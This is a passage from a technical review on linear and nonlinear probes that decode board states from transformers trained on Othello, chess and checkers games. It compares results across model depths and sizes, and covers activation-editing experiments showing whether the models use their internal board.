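| | 6 | 512 | 36.7 | 99.9997 | 0.0002 |

Othello and chess boards have 64 squares, and a checkers board has 32 playable squares. Walker and Lyons use 75 labels for a board. The figures for the shallower Othello models are estimates from the matching layers of the eight-layer model.

The last column is more informative than accuracy, because improvements near 100% accuracy look small. Doubling the depth of the chess model removes more than half of its errors, although accuracy rises by only 0.5 percentage points. Doubling the depth of the checkers model from four to eight layers raises accuracy by 6.6 points but removes only a third of its errors.

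### Layer by layer in Othello

Hazineh and colleagues trained models with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. They report that, on 500 unseen games (29,500 predictions), five of the models predicted legal moves 94.9%, 98.6%, 99.7%, 99.6% and 99.9% of the time. The model with one layer and one head had the lowest rate.

Changing the number of heads doesn't change the parameter count, because the heads divide the same width between them. With a single head, a one-layer model has to average over both players' moves using one set of weights. With eight, some heads can collect one player's moves while others collect the opponent's, and Hazineh and colleagues found both kinds in their one-layer, eight-head model. The 98.6% figure probably comes from this model, in which case the share of illegal moves fell from 5.1% to 1.4% without any extra parameters.

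The results for the eight-layer model show how quickly the board representation forms across layers. The last column uses Garg's method to show how much of the gap between 81% and 100% the accuracy covers. A predictor can reach 81% from who placed each disc.

| After layer | Squares correct (%) | Wrong squares per board | Headroom recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8 | 5.9 | 52 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 3.3 | 73 |
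| 3 | 97.1 | 1.9 | 85 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 1.1 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 0.6 | 95 |
| 6 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 97 |
| 7 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 97 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 97 |

These accuracies are within 0.1 percentage points of those Nanda and colleagues found in a separately trained model. They also support the earlier inference that the 90.9% reported for that model is the accuracy after the first layer.

Up to layer 6, the errors shrink at a remarkably steady rate. Each layer leaves between 53% and 59% of the wrong squares that the previous one left, so the error after layer ℓ is approximately

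9.2% × 0.56^(ℓ − 1)

This formula predicts an error of 0.16% after layer 8, but the actual error stays at 0.5%. Labelling mistakes after passes are probably not the main reason, because Cao and colleagues avoided them and still got no more than 99.5% accuracy after any of the last three layers. It seems more likely that the remaining errors come from late positions, where the board matters less for finding legal moves, and that the last layers mostly work on the prediction.

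Hazineh and colleagues also found that a probe on a given layer of an Othello model has about the same board accuracy whatever the model's depth. The first-layer probe, for example, does equally well in models with one, four and eight layers. Adding layers improves board accuracy up to about layer 6, but not beyond. This holds for models of 3 to 25 million parameters trained on random games.

### Does extra depth extend the computation or stretch it?

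Let a(ℓ, L) be the probe accuracy after layer ℓ of a model with L layers. If a deeper model computes the same things in its early layers as a shallower one and uses the extra layers for further computation, accuracy depends only on ℓ. If it instead spreads the same computation over more layers, accuracy depends on ℓ / L.

In the Othello results, layer 4 of the eight-layer model matches layer 4 of the four-layer model in accuracy. This fits extension, where a deeper model does the same work in its early layers and adds more layers after them. If the deeper model stretched the same work over all its layers, its layer 4 should match layer 2 of the four-layer model, since both are halfway through.

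The chess results fit stretching. Karvonen's 8-layer model represents the board most accurately after layer 6, while the 16-layer model does not reach similar accuracy until layer 12. Both layers are three quarters of the way through their models. Under extension, the 16-layer model would have represented the board equally well after layer 6 and could have used the other ten layers to choose a move. Karvonen found the delay surprising because computing the board early would seem most efficient.

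The most plausible reason for the disagreement is that the two series cover different depths. A model with one to four layers has none to spare, so it has to do as much as it can in each. A 16-layer model has more layers than it needs to compute the board, and training doesn't penalise it for finishing late as long as later layers can still use the result. A weakness of this explanation is that the eight-layer Othello model also had layers to spare, since its board stopped improving after layer 6, yet it didn't compute the board more slowly than the four-layer model.

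The training games may also contribute, because a model trained on human games has to compute more than the board state. If the chess models compute the board, the candidate moves and the players' skill in parallel, as Karvonen suggests, a deeper model might spread all three over more layers. The chess models also take single characters as input, so they need some layers to combine the characters into moves.

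A third possibility is chance, since Karvonen trained only one model per depth, and another run of the 16-layer model might have produced its board in an earlier layer. The exact layer where accuracy peaks is also poor evidence when accuracy barely changes between layers. In the results of Cao and colleagues, the last three layers differ by 0.08 percentage points, or 0.05 squares per board. Karvonen's comparison is more robust, because the deeper model did not catch up with the shallower one until layer 12.

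Testing Othello models with 16 and 32 layers would largely explain this difference. If their board representations were complete after layer 6, the cause would be the game or its notation. If they were not complete until layer 12 of 16 or layer 24 of 32, the cause would be the number of spare layers.

In chess, the deeper model represents the board more accurately. Karvonen's F1 scores, averaged over the six kinds of piece, rise from 0.993 to 0.9965 for the player's own pieces and from 0.9825 to 0.990 for the opponent's. Most kinds of piece improve, but both kings and the player's own pawns score up to 0.003 lower in the deeper model, and the opponent's queen scores the same. The opponent's pieces are harder to read in both models, possibly because the opponent has just moved and the models have had the least opportunity to process that move.

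### Checkers: depth and training time

Joshi and colleagues trained checkers models with 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers on the same human games and probed every layer. They also had each model generate 100 games and counted how many were legal from start to finish.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares correct after layer 1 (%) | 72.6 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| After layer 2 | – | 79.2 | 78.4 | 80.2 |
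| After layer 4 | – | – | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| Best layer | 72.6 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 86.6 |
| Best layer, untrained network | 76.1 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 75.7 |
| Legal games after 300,000 training steps (%) | 0 | 6 | 90 | 99 |
| Legal games after 600,000 steps (%) | 0 | 93 | 100 | 100 |

In checkers, as in Othello, a given layer scores about the same whatever the model's depth, except in the one-layer model. Layer 4 scores 80.0% as the last layer of one model and 81.2% in the middle of another. The eight-layer model gains its advantage in layers 5 to 7, which the other models lack. The checkers results therefore support extension. They come from human games in a character-by-character notation, the same combination Karvonen used in chess, which makes it less likely that the notation or the human games explain the stretching in chess.

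However, the boards decoded from the checkers models are so inaccurate that they give only weak support to any account of how models compute a board. The four-layer model writes only legal games, but its probe gets just 3.9 percentage points more squares right than a probe on an untrained network. The one-layer model's probe gets fewer squares right than a probe on an untrained network. Training apparently made that model's only layer better at predicting characters but reduced the information it holds about the board.

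The last two rows show how much a comparison of depths can depend on when training stops. The two-layer model wrote 6 legal games out of 100 after 300,000 steps and 93 after 600,000. The earlier result alone would have suggested that two layers are too few for checkers. All four models trained for the same number of steps, but the shallow ones seem to need more steps to reach the same legal-move rate. The two-layer model may also have memorised its few training games during the extra steps.

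### Models trained on the board itself

Walker and Lyons train all of their networks' weights with the true board after every move as the target, so their scores measure how well an architecture can compute the board when that is its only training objective. A probe score instead measures how much of the board a probe can read from a model trained on moves.

The table gives the share of positions in which the transformers got all 75 labels right. The third column counts only the weights in the layers, not the input and output tables. These transformers have three matrices in each MLP block instead of two, so the count is about 16 × layers × width².

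| Layers and width | All parameters (millions) | Parameters in the layers (millions) | Human games (%) | Random games cut to human lengths (%) | Full-length random games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 26.7 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 × 256 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 74.4 | 39.1 | 8.6 |
| 4 × 384 | 18.1 | 9.4 | 99.86 | 92.5 | 59.5 |
| 6 × 512 | 36.7 | 25.2 | 99.96 | 97.4 | 72.9 |

The total parameter counts usually given for these models, 3 to 40 million, understate how much the models differ. From the smallest transformer to the largest, the total grows by a factor of 12, but the parameters in the layers grow by a factor of 96. Walker and Lyons gave every combination of starting square, destination and promotion its own token, which makes 20,482 tokens with the two special ones. In the smallest transformer, the vectors for these tokens take up 2.6 of the 3.1 million parameters. Only 1,968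 of the moves occur in the training games, so over 90% of these vectors go unused.

On human games, the transformer and the three recurrent networks gain little accuracy beyond about 18 million parameters. They score 99.85–99.94% at that size and 99.95–99.99% at 35 to 43 million. On random games of the same lengths, their scores differ more, and rise from 92.5–98.1% to 96.6–99.0%. A researcher who tested only on human games could easily conclude that all these networks track the board equally well.

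Human games are easier partly because they resemble each other. About 17% of the test positions follow a sequence of moves that also occurs in the training games. But direct repetition doesn't explain the high scores, since the largest transformer still got 99.95% of the remaining positions right when Walker and Lyons excluded these. Common patterns of human play probably help, and they remain after this exclusion.

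The transformers improve most between two and four layers, where the share of human positions with an error falls from 25.6% to 0.14%. The recurrent networks already got between 96.6% and 99.1% right with two layers and 8 to 9 million parameters. A recurrent network can update its stored board once per move, while a two-layer transformer has only two rounds of attention and MLP for the whole game. This suggests that the small transformers had too few sequential steps, though they were also narrower. The largest transformer did better than one of the three recurrent networks on random games cut to human lengths.

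Size helps less on full-length random games, probably because they are much longer than most of the training games. They last 328 moves on average, counting each player's moves separately, compared with 69 for human games. The largest transformer gets 99.99% of the first 20 or so positions right, but only 37.6% between moves 320 and 340, and almost none after move 400. Many of these errors are in the move counters, which matter little for predicting moves. The transformer gets all 64 squares right in 81.3% of positions, and all 75 labels right in 72.9%.

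If errors were independent, Karvonen's 50-million-parameter chess model would have a fully correct board in about 77% of positions from human games. Walker and Lyons' four-layer transformer reaches 99.86% with 18 million parameters. The remaining errors in Karvonen's models are therefore unlikely to come from too few parameters or layers. Training a model to predict the next character only weakly rewards tracking a piece that hardly affects the next move. The task was also harder in some ways, because Karvonen's notation usually omits the square a piece leaves, and a linear probe may miss part of what the model represents.

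### Move errors in larger models

Other researchers have trained much larger models on game records but evaluated their predicted moves instead of probing them for the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven families of language models on Othello, starting each family both from weights pretrained on text and from scratch. The table gives the share of top predictions that were illegal moves for the models trained from scratch on random games.

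| Model | Parameters (billions) | 20,000 games | 200,000 | 2 million | About 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 26.8 | 13.6 | 10.4 | < 0.1 |
| BART | 0.1 | 31.7 | 14.2 | 16.3 | < 0.1 |
| T5 | 0.2 | 28.7 | 15.7 | 10.1 | < 0.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 3 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 7.7 | < 0.1 |
| Llama-2 | 7 | 35.4 | 16.9 | 10.2 | < 0.1 |
| Mistral | 7 | 34.4 | 17.7 | 8.3 | < 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 37.8 | 20.1 | 9.2 | < 0.1 |

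Training on more games improves the accuracy of legal-move prediction. With the full training set, every model family almost always predicts a legal move, so larger models can barely improve on smaller ones.

The effect of size is less clear. Yuan and Søgaard also compared small, medium and large versions of the same model families after training on 20,000 games. The larger versions made fewer errors, and Yuan and Søgaard conclude that size is critical. Between families, however, whether larger models do better depends on the amount of training data. With 200,000 games, the three small models average 14.5% errors and the four large ones 19.0%. With 2 million games, the small models average 12.3% and the large ones 8.9%.

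In the chess models of Toshniwal and colleagues, the effect of size also depended on the amount of training data. After training on 15,000 games, the largest model predicted a legal destination less often than the smallest, but after 200,000 games it did so half a percentage point more often. Size made more difference to predicting the destination the player actually chose, which the models with 85, 113 and 302 million parameters did in 52.0%, 54.0% and 57.0% of cases after 200,000 games.

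Within families, by contrast, larger models did better with only 20,000 games, but the results are too noisy to settle the question. BART made more errors with 2 million games than with 200,000, which is hard to explain except by chance or poor training settings. Yuan and Søgaard used default settings throughout. For Llama-2 and Mistral, they also trained only small added matrices and left the other weights fixed. If they did this for the randomly initialized versions too, most of those models' 7 billion parameters stayed at their random starting values.

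Even if model size clearly affected move errors, it might not have the same effect on how accurately a model represents the board, because the two measures can differ widely, as they do in the checkers models.

### Whether the results support a scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training, usually with a power law. For the probe error E and parameter count N, the simplest version is

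E = A × N^(−α)

Karvonen's two chess models have errors of 0.9% and 0.4%, and the second has twice as many parameters. This gives

α = log(0.9 / 0.4) / log 2 ≈ 1.17

We can learn very little from this calculation. A power law passes exactly through any two points, so the fit is not evidence that error follows one. Rounding alone allows any α between about 0.9 and 1.4, which puts the predicted error for a chess model with a billion parameters anywhere from about 0.005% to 0.03%. Differences in method affect the comparison even more. In an earlier account, Karvonen reported an accuracy of 98.6% for a 16-layer model trained on Lichess games, which would make the larger model less accurate than the smaller one.

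The four points in the checkers series don't follow a power law. The parameter count doubles at each step, but the exponent α changes from 0.40 to 0.06 to 0.58. In Othello, the error falls by a constant factor with each added layer, then levels off. Because the width is fixed, the error falls exponentially with parameter count until it reaches that plateau.

For models trained on the board itself, how much the error rate falls with size depends on the test games. From the 18-million-parameter transformer to the 37-million-parameter one, the share of positions with an error falls by a factor of 3.5 on human games, 2.9 on random games cut to human lengths and 1.5 on full-length random games. The corresponding values of α are about 1.8, 1.5 and 0.6. The factor for human games is also unreliable because both models make so few errors on them. Walker and Lyons' 95% confidence intervals for the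 error rate run from 0.11% to 0.18% for the smaller transformer and from 0.01% to 0.08% for the larger one, so the true factor could be below 2 or above 10. These intervals account only for the choice of test games, not for variation between training runs, because each model was trained once.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, show how much data a proper fit takes. They trained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from Lichess. They combined these sizes with 11 amounts of computation, which gave training runs of about 200 million to 52 billion tokens. To these runs they fitted a law for the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The usual form, with T for the number of training tokens, is

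loss = E₀ + A / N^α + B / T^β

This scaling law has five unknown constants. Each series of probes on game-playing models covers only two to four model sizes and one amount of training data, which is not enough to determine them. The results support a ranking of sizes within each series, but not a scaling law.

### Above 100 million parameters

No one appears to have published a series of board probes for models above 100 million parameters. The largest probed models trained only on game records are *chessLLM*, with 94.4 million parameters, and Balogh and Jelasity's chess models, which have 86 million each and share the same depth and width.

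In *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, Modenbach (2026) probed two language models that had learned chess only as part of ordinary text, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, without training them further. The models received a list of moves in standard notation and a request for the best next move. Modenbach trained 737 linear probes, each for one yes-or-no question in the relative encoding, such as whether one of the player's own knights stands on f3.

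| | Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate probe (%) | 82.5 | 76.0 |
| Median probe (%) | 96.6 | 88.7 |
| Most accurate probe (%) | 100.0 | 98.9 |

Guessing would score about 50%, because Modenbach chose the positions so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common for each question. The results therefore show that both models represent much of the board linearly, but not that they represent it as well as Karvonen's much smaller models. A position has at most 32 pieces, so at least 705 of the 737 questions have the answer "no". If a typical probe is wrong 3.4% of the time on those, the probes for Qwen2.5-32B would together falsely detect about 24 pieces. In one of Modenbach's examples, the model also writes out the position with White's king on d1, although the king has never left e1.

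Probes decode the board more accurately from Qwen2.5-32B than from the smaller Mistral-Small-24B, but the models also differ in training data and depth, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Modenbach found the best probes at layer 20 of 64 in Qwen (31% of the way through) and layer 30 of 40 in Mistral (75%), so neither a fixed layer number nor a fixed relative depth predicts where to look for the board in an unfamiliar language model.

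The models that Shen and colleagues trained would be a much better test. They include three with 6 layers and widths of 256, 384 and 512, and three of width 512 with 6, 8 and 12 layers, so probes could separate the effect of width from that of depth. The series goes up to 32 layers and a billion parameters. Shen and colleagues have published models from the project, but they measured loss and puzzle-solving rather than how accurately the models represent the board.

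## Editing the inner board: evidence that models use it

A probe can read a board that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the board, researchers run the model on a game, alter the residual stream partway through the layers so that it encodes a slightly different board, and check the predictions after the remaining layers run.

The edit does not change the list of moves. The predictions should fit the altered board if the remaining layers work out the legal moves from the encoded board, and the true board if they find legal moves in some other way. An edit can also damage the model, in which case the predictions fit neither board.

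### Flipping one disc

Suppose an Othello game opens f5, f6. Black has discs on e4, d5 and f5, White has discs on d4, e5 and f6, and it is Black's turn. Now flip e5 from white to black inside the model and leave the other squares alone. Three of Black's moves should change status:

| Black's move | True board | Board with e5 black | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| c4 | legal | legal | outflanks d4, with e4 at the other end |
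| d3 | legal | legal | outflanks d4, with d5 at the other end |
| f7 | legal | legal | outflanks f6, with f5 at the other end |
| e6 | legal | illegal | e5 is no longer an enemy disc |
| c3 | illegal | legal | outflanks d4, with e5 at the other end |
| g7 | illegal | legal | outflanks f6, with e5 at the other end |

No legal game leads to the altered board, because White's move to f6 always turns e5 white. The model therefore cannot have learned the right answer from games that reached this position.

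To score an edit, Li and colleagues take the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board (here five). They count the false positives (predicted moves that are illegal there) and the false negatives (legal moves missing from the top five), then add the two. An unedited model would predict c4, d3, f7, e6 and a fifth square. It would make two errors if the fifth square is c3 or g7, and four otherwise.

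Both sets contain N moves, so every missing move comes with a wrong one. A position with any mistake therefore adds at least two errors to the averages below.

### Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe

Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT with their nonlinear probes, which label squares black, white or empty. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′) / ∂x

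Here x is the residual stream vector at the latest move, p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the altered board and α is the step size. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives the altered board a low probability. For the example above, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on f5, f6 up to the end of layer 4.
2. Apply the layer-4 probe to x and compute the loss for "e5 is black".
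3. Move x a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat until the probe reports a black disc.
4. Run layer 5 on the altered vector, then edit its output in the same way with the layer-5 probe. Do the same after layers 6, 7 and 8.
5. Compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

A single edit may not last, because the attention heads in the next layer read the earlier positions, which still contain the original game. In one case, Li and colleagues flipped a disc after layer 5, and the probe showed it back in its old colour after layer 6. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the model stopped restoring the old colour.

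The test covered 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12 with an edit on the reachable boards, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Since errors come in pairs, the model's predictions after the edit were exactly right on at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones.

The edits worked best when they started at layer 4. Earlier layers do not yet represent the board reliably, and starting much later leaves too few layers to compute new moves from the edited board.

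Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter for a given move. They changed one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the move fell. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if the model also uses the board to judge which moves are good.

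### Adding a single direction

Gradient descent can change x in any way that satisfies the probe, so the result does not reveal much about how the model encodes the board. Nanda and colleagues made a much simpler edit. Their linear probe already supplies a direction for each square and state, such as "e5 is mine", and they added that direction to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αd

The edit added the probe's direction d, scaled by a fixed strength α, in every layer. In the example, Black is to move and e5 is white, so adding the direction for "e5 is mine" flips the disc to black. Adding the direction for "e5 is empty" would erase it.

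| Edit, 1,000 test positions | Errors without edit | Gradient descent | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simple edit works at least as well as gradient descent. Together with the probe results, this is strong evidence that the model stores the board as these directions and reads it from them.

The later layers must be combining the edited square with the rest of the encoded board, because the same direction has to produce different changes in different positions. Flipping e5 to "mine" makes c3 legal only if d4 holds an enemy disc and c3 is empty, and in most positions it should affect other moves or none. If the "e5 is mine" direction always raised or lowered the scores of the same moves, such as c3 and g7, it could not bring the average down to 0.10 errors.

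Lee and colleagues repeated the test with both ordinary linear probes and their factored probe, which splits the board into squares and colours. They also edited several squares at once, and the errors stayed near zero. However, for each test position they tried every combination of ten strengths per edited square, which makes 1,000 attempts when three squares are edited. Their result shows what well-chosen edits can achieve, but it is weaker evidence of how reliable an edit is when the strength is fixed in advance.

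### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen tested his chess models by deleting pieces. He let the model choose a move, say the pawn from c2 to c3, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream. The text of the game stayed the same. He then sampled five moves from the edited model and checked them against a board without the pawn. Over 5,000 positions, the percentages of legal moves were:

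| Model | Board without the piece, no edit | Board without the piece, after edit | Original board, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, 50 million parameters | 40.5 | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| 8 layers, 25 million parameters | 41.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 |

The first column is low because the unedited model often moves the piece that is supposed to be gone. An edit could raise this figure just by discouraging moves with that piece, without otherwise changing the board.

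The last column helps to rule this out. For the 16-layer model, 92.0% of moves are legal without the piece and only 85.4% are legal with it, so at least 6.6% are legal only because the piece is gone. For the 8-layer model, the figure is at least 8.6%. These are moves such as a queen going from d3 to c2, which the player's own pawn would otherwise occupy. The unedited models almost never make such moves, since at least 99.8% of their moves are legal on the original board. So the edit also frees the square for other pieces.

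The edits are less precise in chess than in Othello. After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the probe no longer showed it, but the player's other pawns also became less distinct. Some of the remaining errors come from making every edit at the same strength. When he searched for a suitable strength for each move, about 98% of moves were legal.

The two models barely differ on this test. Doubling the depth more than halves the probe's error, but the share of illegal moves after an edit falls only from 9.6% to 8.0%. Karvonen chose the layers and strengths separately for each model, without an exhaustive search, so even this small difference may come from the tuning.

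### Which layers and models use the board

Editing several consecutive layers shows that the model uses its inner board, but not where it does so. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the natural cross-section of a transformer is a single layer across all positions. The Othello edits instead change one position across several layers, while information from the unedited game continues to enter.

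Edits to a single layer locate the use more precisely. Karvonen tried this with the 8-layer chess model, for which 41.0% of moves are legal without any edit:

| Layer edited | Legal moves without the piece (%) | Change from no edit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
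| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

Editing layer 1 or 2 gives worse results than not editing at all, so at that depth the added vector must be disrupting something else. Editing works best at layer 5, just before layer 6, where the probe is most accurate. It has almost no effect by layer 8, where the model's move is already determined.

Othello models show a similar pattern. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a model the same size as Othello-GPT and replaced its entire encoded board at once. The method runs the probe backwards by multiplying the board from another game by the pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix. The resulting vector of 512 numbers then overwrites the residual stream. This wipes out everything the probe doesn't read, yet the model could still tell legal moves on the new board from illegal ones. In about 28,000 tests, the replacement worked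 best after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6.

Hazineh and colleagues compared models of different depths. They took two games that differed only in the last move and edited one layer in the second game so that the probe would read the board of the first. Then they measured how similar the scores for the next move became between the two games, using cosine similarity averaged over 50 games. The table puts their findings next to the probe accuracies:

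| Where they edited | Squares correct (%) | Effect on the predicted moves |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | about 91 | none |
| Four-layer model with one attention head | about 98 at its best layer | much as in the eight-layer model |
| Eight-layer model, middle layers | 98–99.5 | strong, especially early in the game |
| Eight-layer model, last two layers | 99.5 | none |

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses its board. It is highest in two layers where edits do nothing. It also rises smoothly with model depth, and is only about seven percentage points lower in the one-layer model than in the four-layer one, even though the one-layer model does not use its board at all. The four-layer model, with about 13 million parameters, uses its board much as the 25-million-parameter model does.

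Response to edits is therefore a better measure than probe accuracy for comparing models of different sizes. Probes may read the board equally well from two models that find their moves in completely different ways, and only a model that uses its board can contain a circuit that computes moves from it. Probe accuracy also leaves little room to distinguish models once it passes 99%.

The evidence on depth is still limited, because fifty games is a small sample and cosine similarity is harder to interpret than a count of wrong moves. It is also unclear whether a model needs two, three or four layers before it starts using the board. The results cover Othello models of 3 to 25 million parameters, and the chess edits extend the range to about 85 million.

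A failed edit is also weaker evidence than a successful one. The model may ignore the board, or the edit may have used the wrong strength or layer. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT changed its predictions only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or may undo the edit. The negative result for the one-layer model is convincing because that model has no layer after the board representation that could work out moves from it.

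*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a better-controlled failed edit in a much deeper model, a 28-layer language model trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game. The edit pushed the model's activations along a middle-layer direction for whose turn it is, and the output stayed intact. Pushes of the same size in random directions disrupted the output, so the edit was large enough to have had an effect. The model apparently does not use that direction to choose its move, even though whose turn it is can be decoded from its activations.

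When the whole vector at layer 25 was replaced with the vector from a similar board, the same model predicted the best move for that other board in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 with a vector from an unrelated board. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. Late edits fail in the Othello result, but the difference may come from the kind of edit. A whole vector from a late layer may already contain the chosen move, so transferring it can change the prediction even if no later layer uses the board.

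### Side effects and excessive strength

An edit to one square can spill over to others. If d₁ and d₂ are the directions for two squares, adding αd₁ changes the probe's score for the second square by

α (d₁ · d₂)

This is zero only if the directions are at right angles. In Baldwin's example, flipping a1 should not have changed the legal moves. But the directions for a1 and b2 overlapped, so b2 flipped as well. The model then gave a low probability to b4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the board that the probe now showed.

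The overlap may be in the model or only in the probe. Discs on neighbouring squares often have the same colour, so a probe trained for accuracy may use b2 as a clue to a1 even if the model stores them separately. Li and colleagues added a penalty for changes to other squares, but it did not clearly reduce errors. With edits starting at layer 5, the average was 0.22 errors without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on its weight.

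Baldwin also changed the encoded turn from White to Black after layer 1. The board did not change immediately, but over the next few layers the model rebuilt most of it with "mine" and "yours" swapped. The model therefore uses the turn to compute the board. The rebuilt board contained mistakes, and the model gave two illegal moves about the same probability as the legal ones.

Edits can also push activations outside the range that the later layers normally receive. Davis and Sukthankar measured this in a 12-layer chess model by deleting the piece that the model was about to move in 500 games. They varied the strength η, which sets the length of the added vector relative to the normalised residual stream. At a well-chosen strength, the edits succeeded 92% of the time. If the strength was too low, the model still tried to move the missing piece, and if it was too high, the edit corrupted the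 rest of the board. The best strength at move n was roughly

η = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ⁿ

This falls from about 0.56 at the first move to just over 0.3 by the fifth. The range of strengths that work also narrows as the game goes on. Chawla and colleagues warn that their edits, which add a direction in all eight layers of an Othello model, may be stronger than necessary.

Overly strong edits are a problem mainly for negative results and for measuring how much a model relies on its inner board. They cannot easily explain the successful edits, because a corrupted model would be unlikely to switch to exactly the moves that the altered board allows.

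### Edits from sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what researchers have labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for directions without labels. It learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a few directions out of a large collection:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The d's are the directions, b is a constant vector, and nearly all of the f's are zero for any given x. Ideally, each direction stands for one fact. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* found some directions like this in Karvonen's 8-layer chess model, including one for the player to move having a knight on f3. Such directions should, in principle, allow edits with fewer side effects.

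In practice, edits based on autoencoders have done worse than edits from ordinary linear probes. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained an autoencoder with 12,288 directions for each layer of a 12-layer chess model. They built edits either by training a linear probe on the autoencoder's activations and converting its weights back into a residual stream vector, or by comparing the average activations in positions with and without a given piece. Edits based on the autoencoders succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 88% for edits from ordinary linear probes.

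An autoencoder rebuilds the activations only approximately and may lose details of the board. This is a more likely reason for the gap than the lack of labels, which can't fully explain it because both ways of building the edits used labels. Davis and colleagues tested one type of autoencoder on one model, so other designs might do better.

Ordinary probes do not always give the best direction for an edit. When Karvonen edited the model's encoding of player skill, a skill vector computed from average activations worked better than the probe's direction. After random openings, the 8-layer model won 31.3% of its games with the skill vector and 24.7% with the probe's direction. A probe is trained to tell cases apart, and the best direction for that is not necessarily the one that later layers use.

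## Accurate probes alongside illegal moves

Successful edits show that a model uses its encoded board in the positions researchers tested. Those positions, like the ones behind most probe scores, mostly come from games similar to the training data. A probe can therefore have high average accuracy even if the model's board is wrong or unused in other kinds of games. The most serious argument against inferring a world model from probe accuracy comes from researchers who looked for such games.

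### Same board, same continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its tests on the fact that the current state determines every legal continuation. In chess, `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6` and `g1f3 b8c6 e2e4 e7e5` lead to the same position, so the same continuations are legal after both. If two sequences lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after one sequence but not the other.

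That continuation can be long. After g1f3 g8f6, White still has the right to castle kingside. After g1f3 g8f6 h1g1 f6g8 g1h1 g8f6, the pieces stand on the same squares, but White has lost that right because the rook has moved. The legal next moves are the same in both states, since the bishop on f1 blocks castling. The shortest continuation that is legal in only one of them is five moves long, for example g2g3 a7a6 f1g2 a6a5 e1g1. Checking only the next move therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes the two states.

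The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same board. The model continues the first sequence to the end of the game 30 times, and it must also give every move in these continuations a probability above 1% after the second sequence. A single exception counts as failure. The distinction test takes two different boards and uses continuations that are possible after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after only that board. Precision is the share of continuations the model allows after only one board that are in fact possible after only that board.

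Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had released. They also replaced some of each model's moves with random legal ones and counted the games that stayed legal to the end.

| | Untrained | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
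| Legal games, no moves replaced | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | – | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | – | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The model trained on random games passes the compression test almost perfectly, which is strong evidence that it treats identical boards the same way regardless of the moves that led to them. The championship model scores zero, but this exaggerates how badly it fails. Each test uses thirty continuations of about 50 moves, which gives the model about 1,500 chances to fail. If its predictions were inconsistent on only 0.3% of moves, independently, it would pass about 1% of the time.

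The 1% threshold also suits the model trained on random games better than the one trained on championship games. The random-game model typically gives each legal move a probability of around 10% and illegal moves almost none. The championship model gives many legal but poor moves a probability near 1%, so the order of earlier moves can shift them above or below the threshold. The model may be right to take that order into account, because how players reached a position is evidence of how they will continue. The test boards also came from random games, which are unfamiliar to the championship model.

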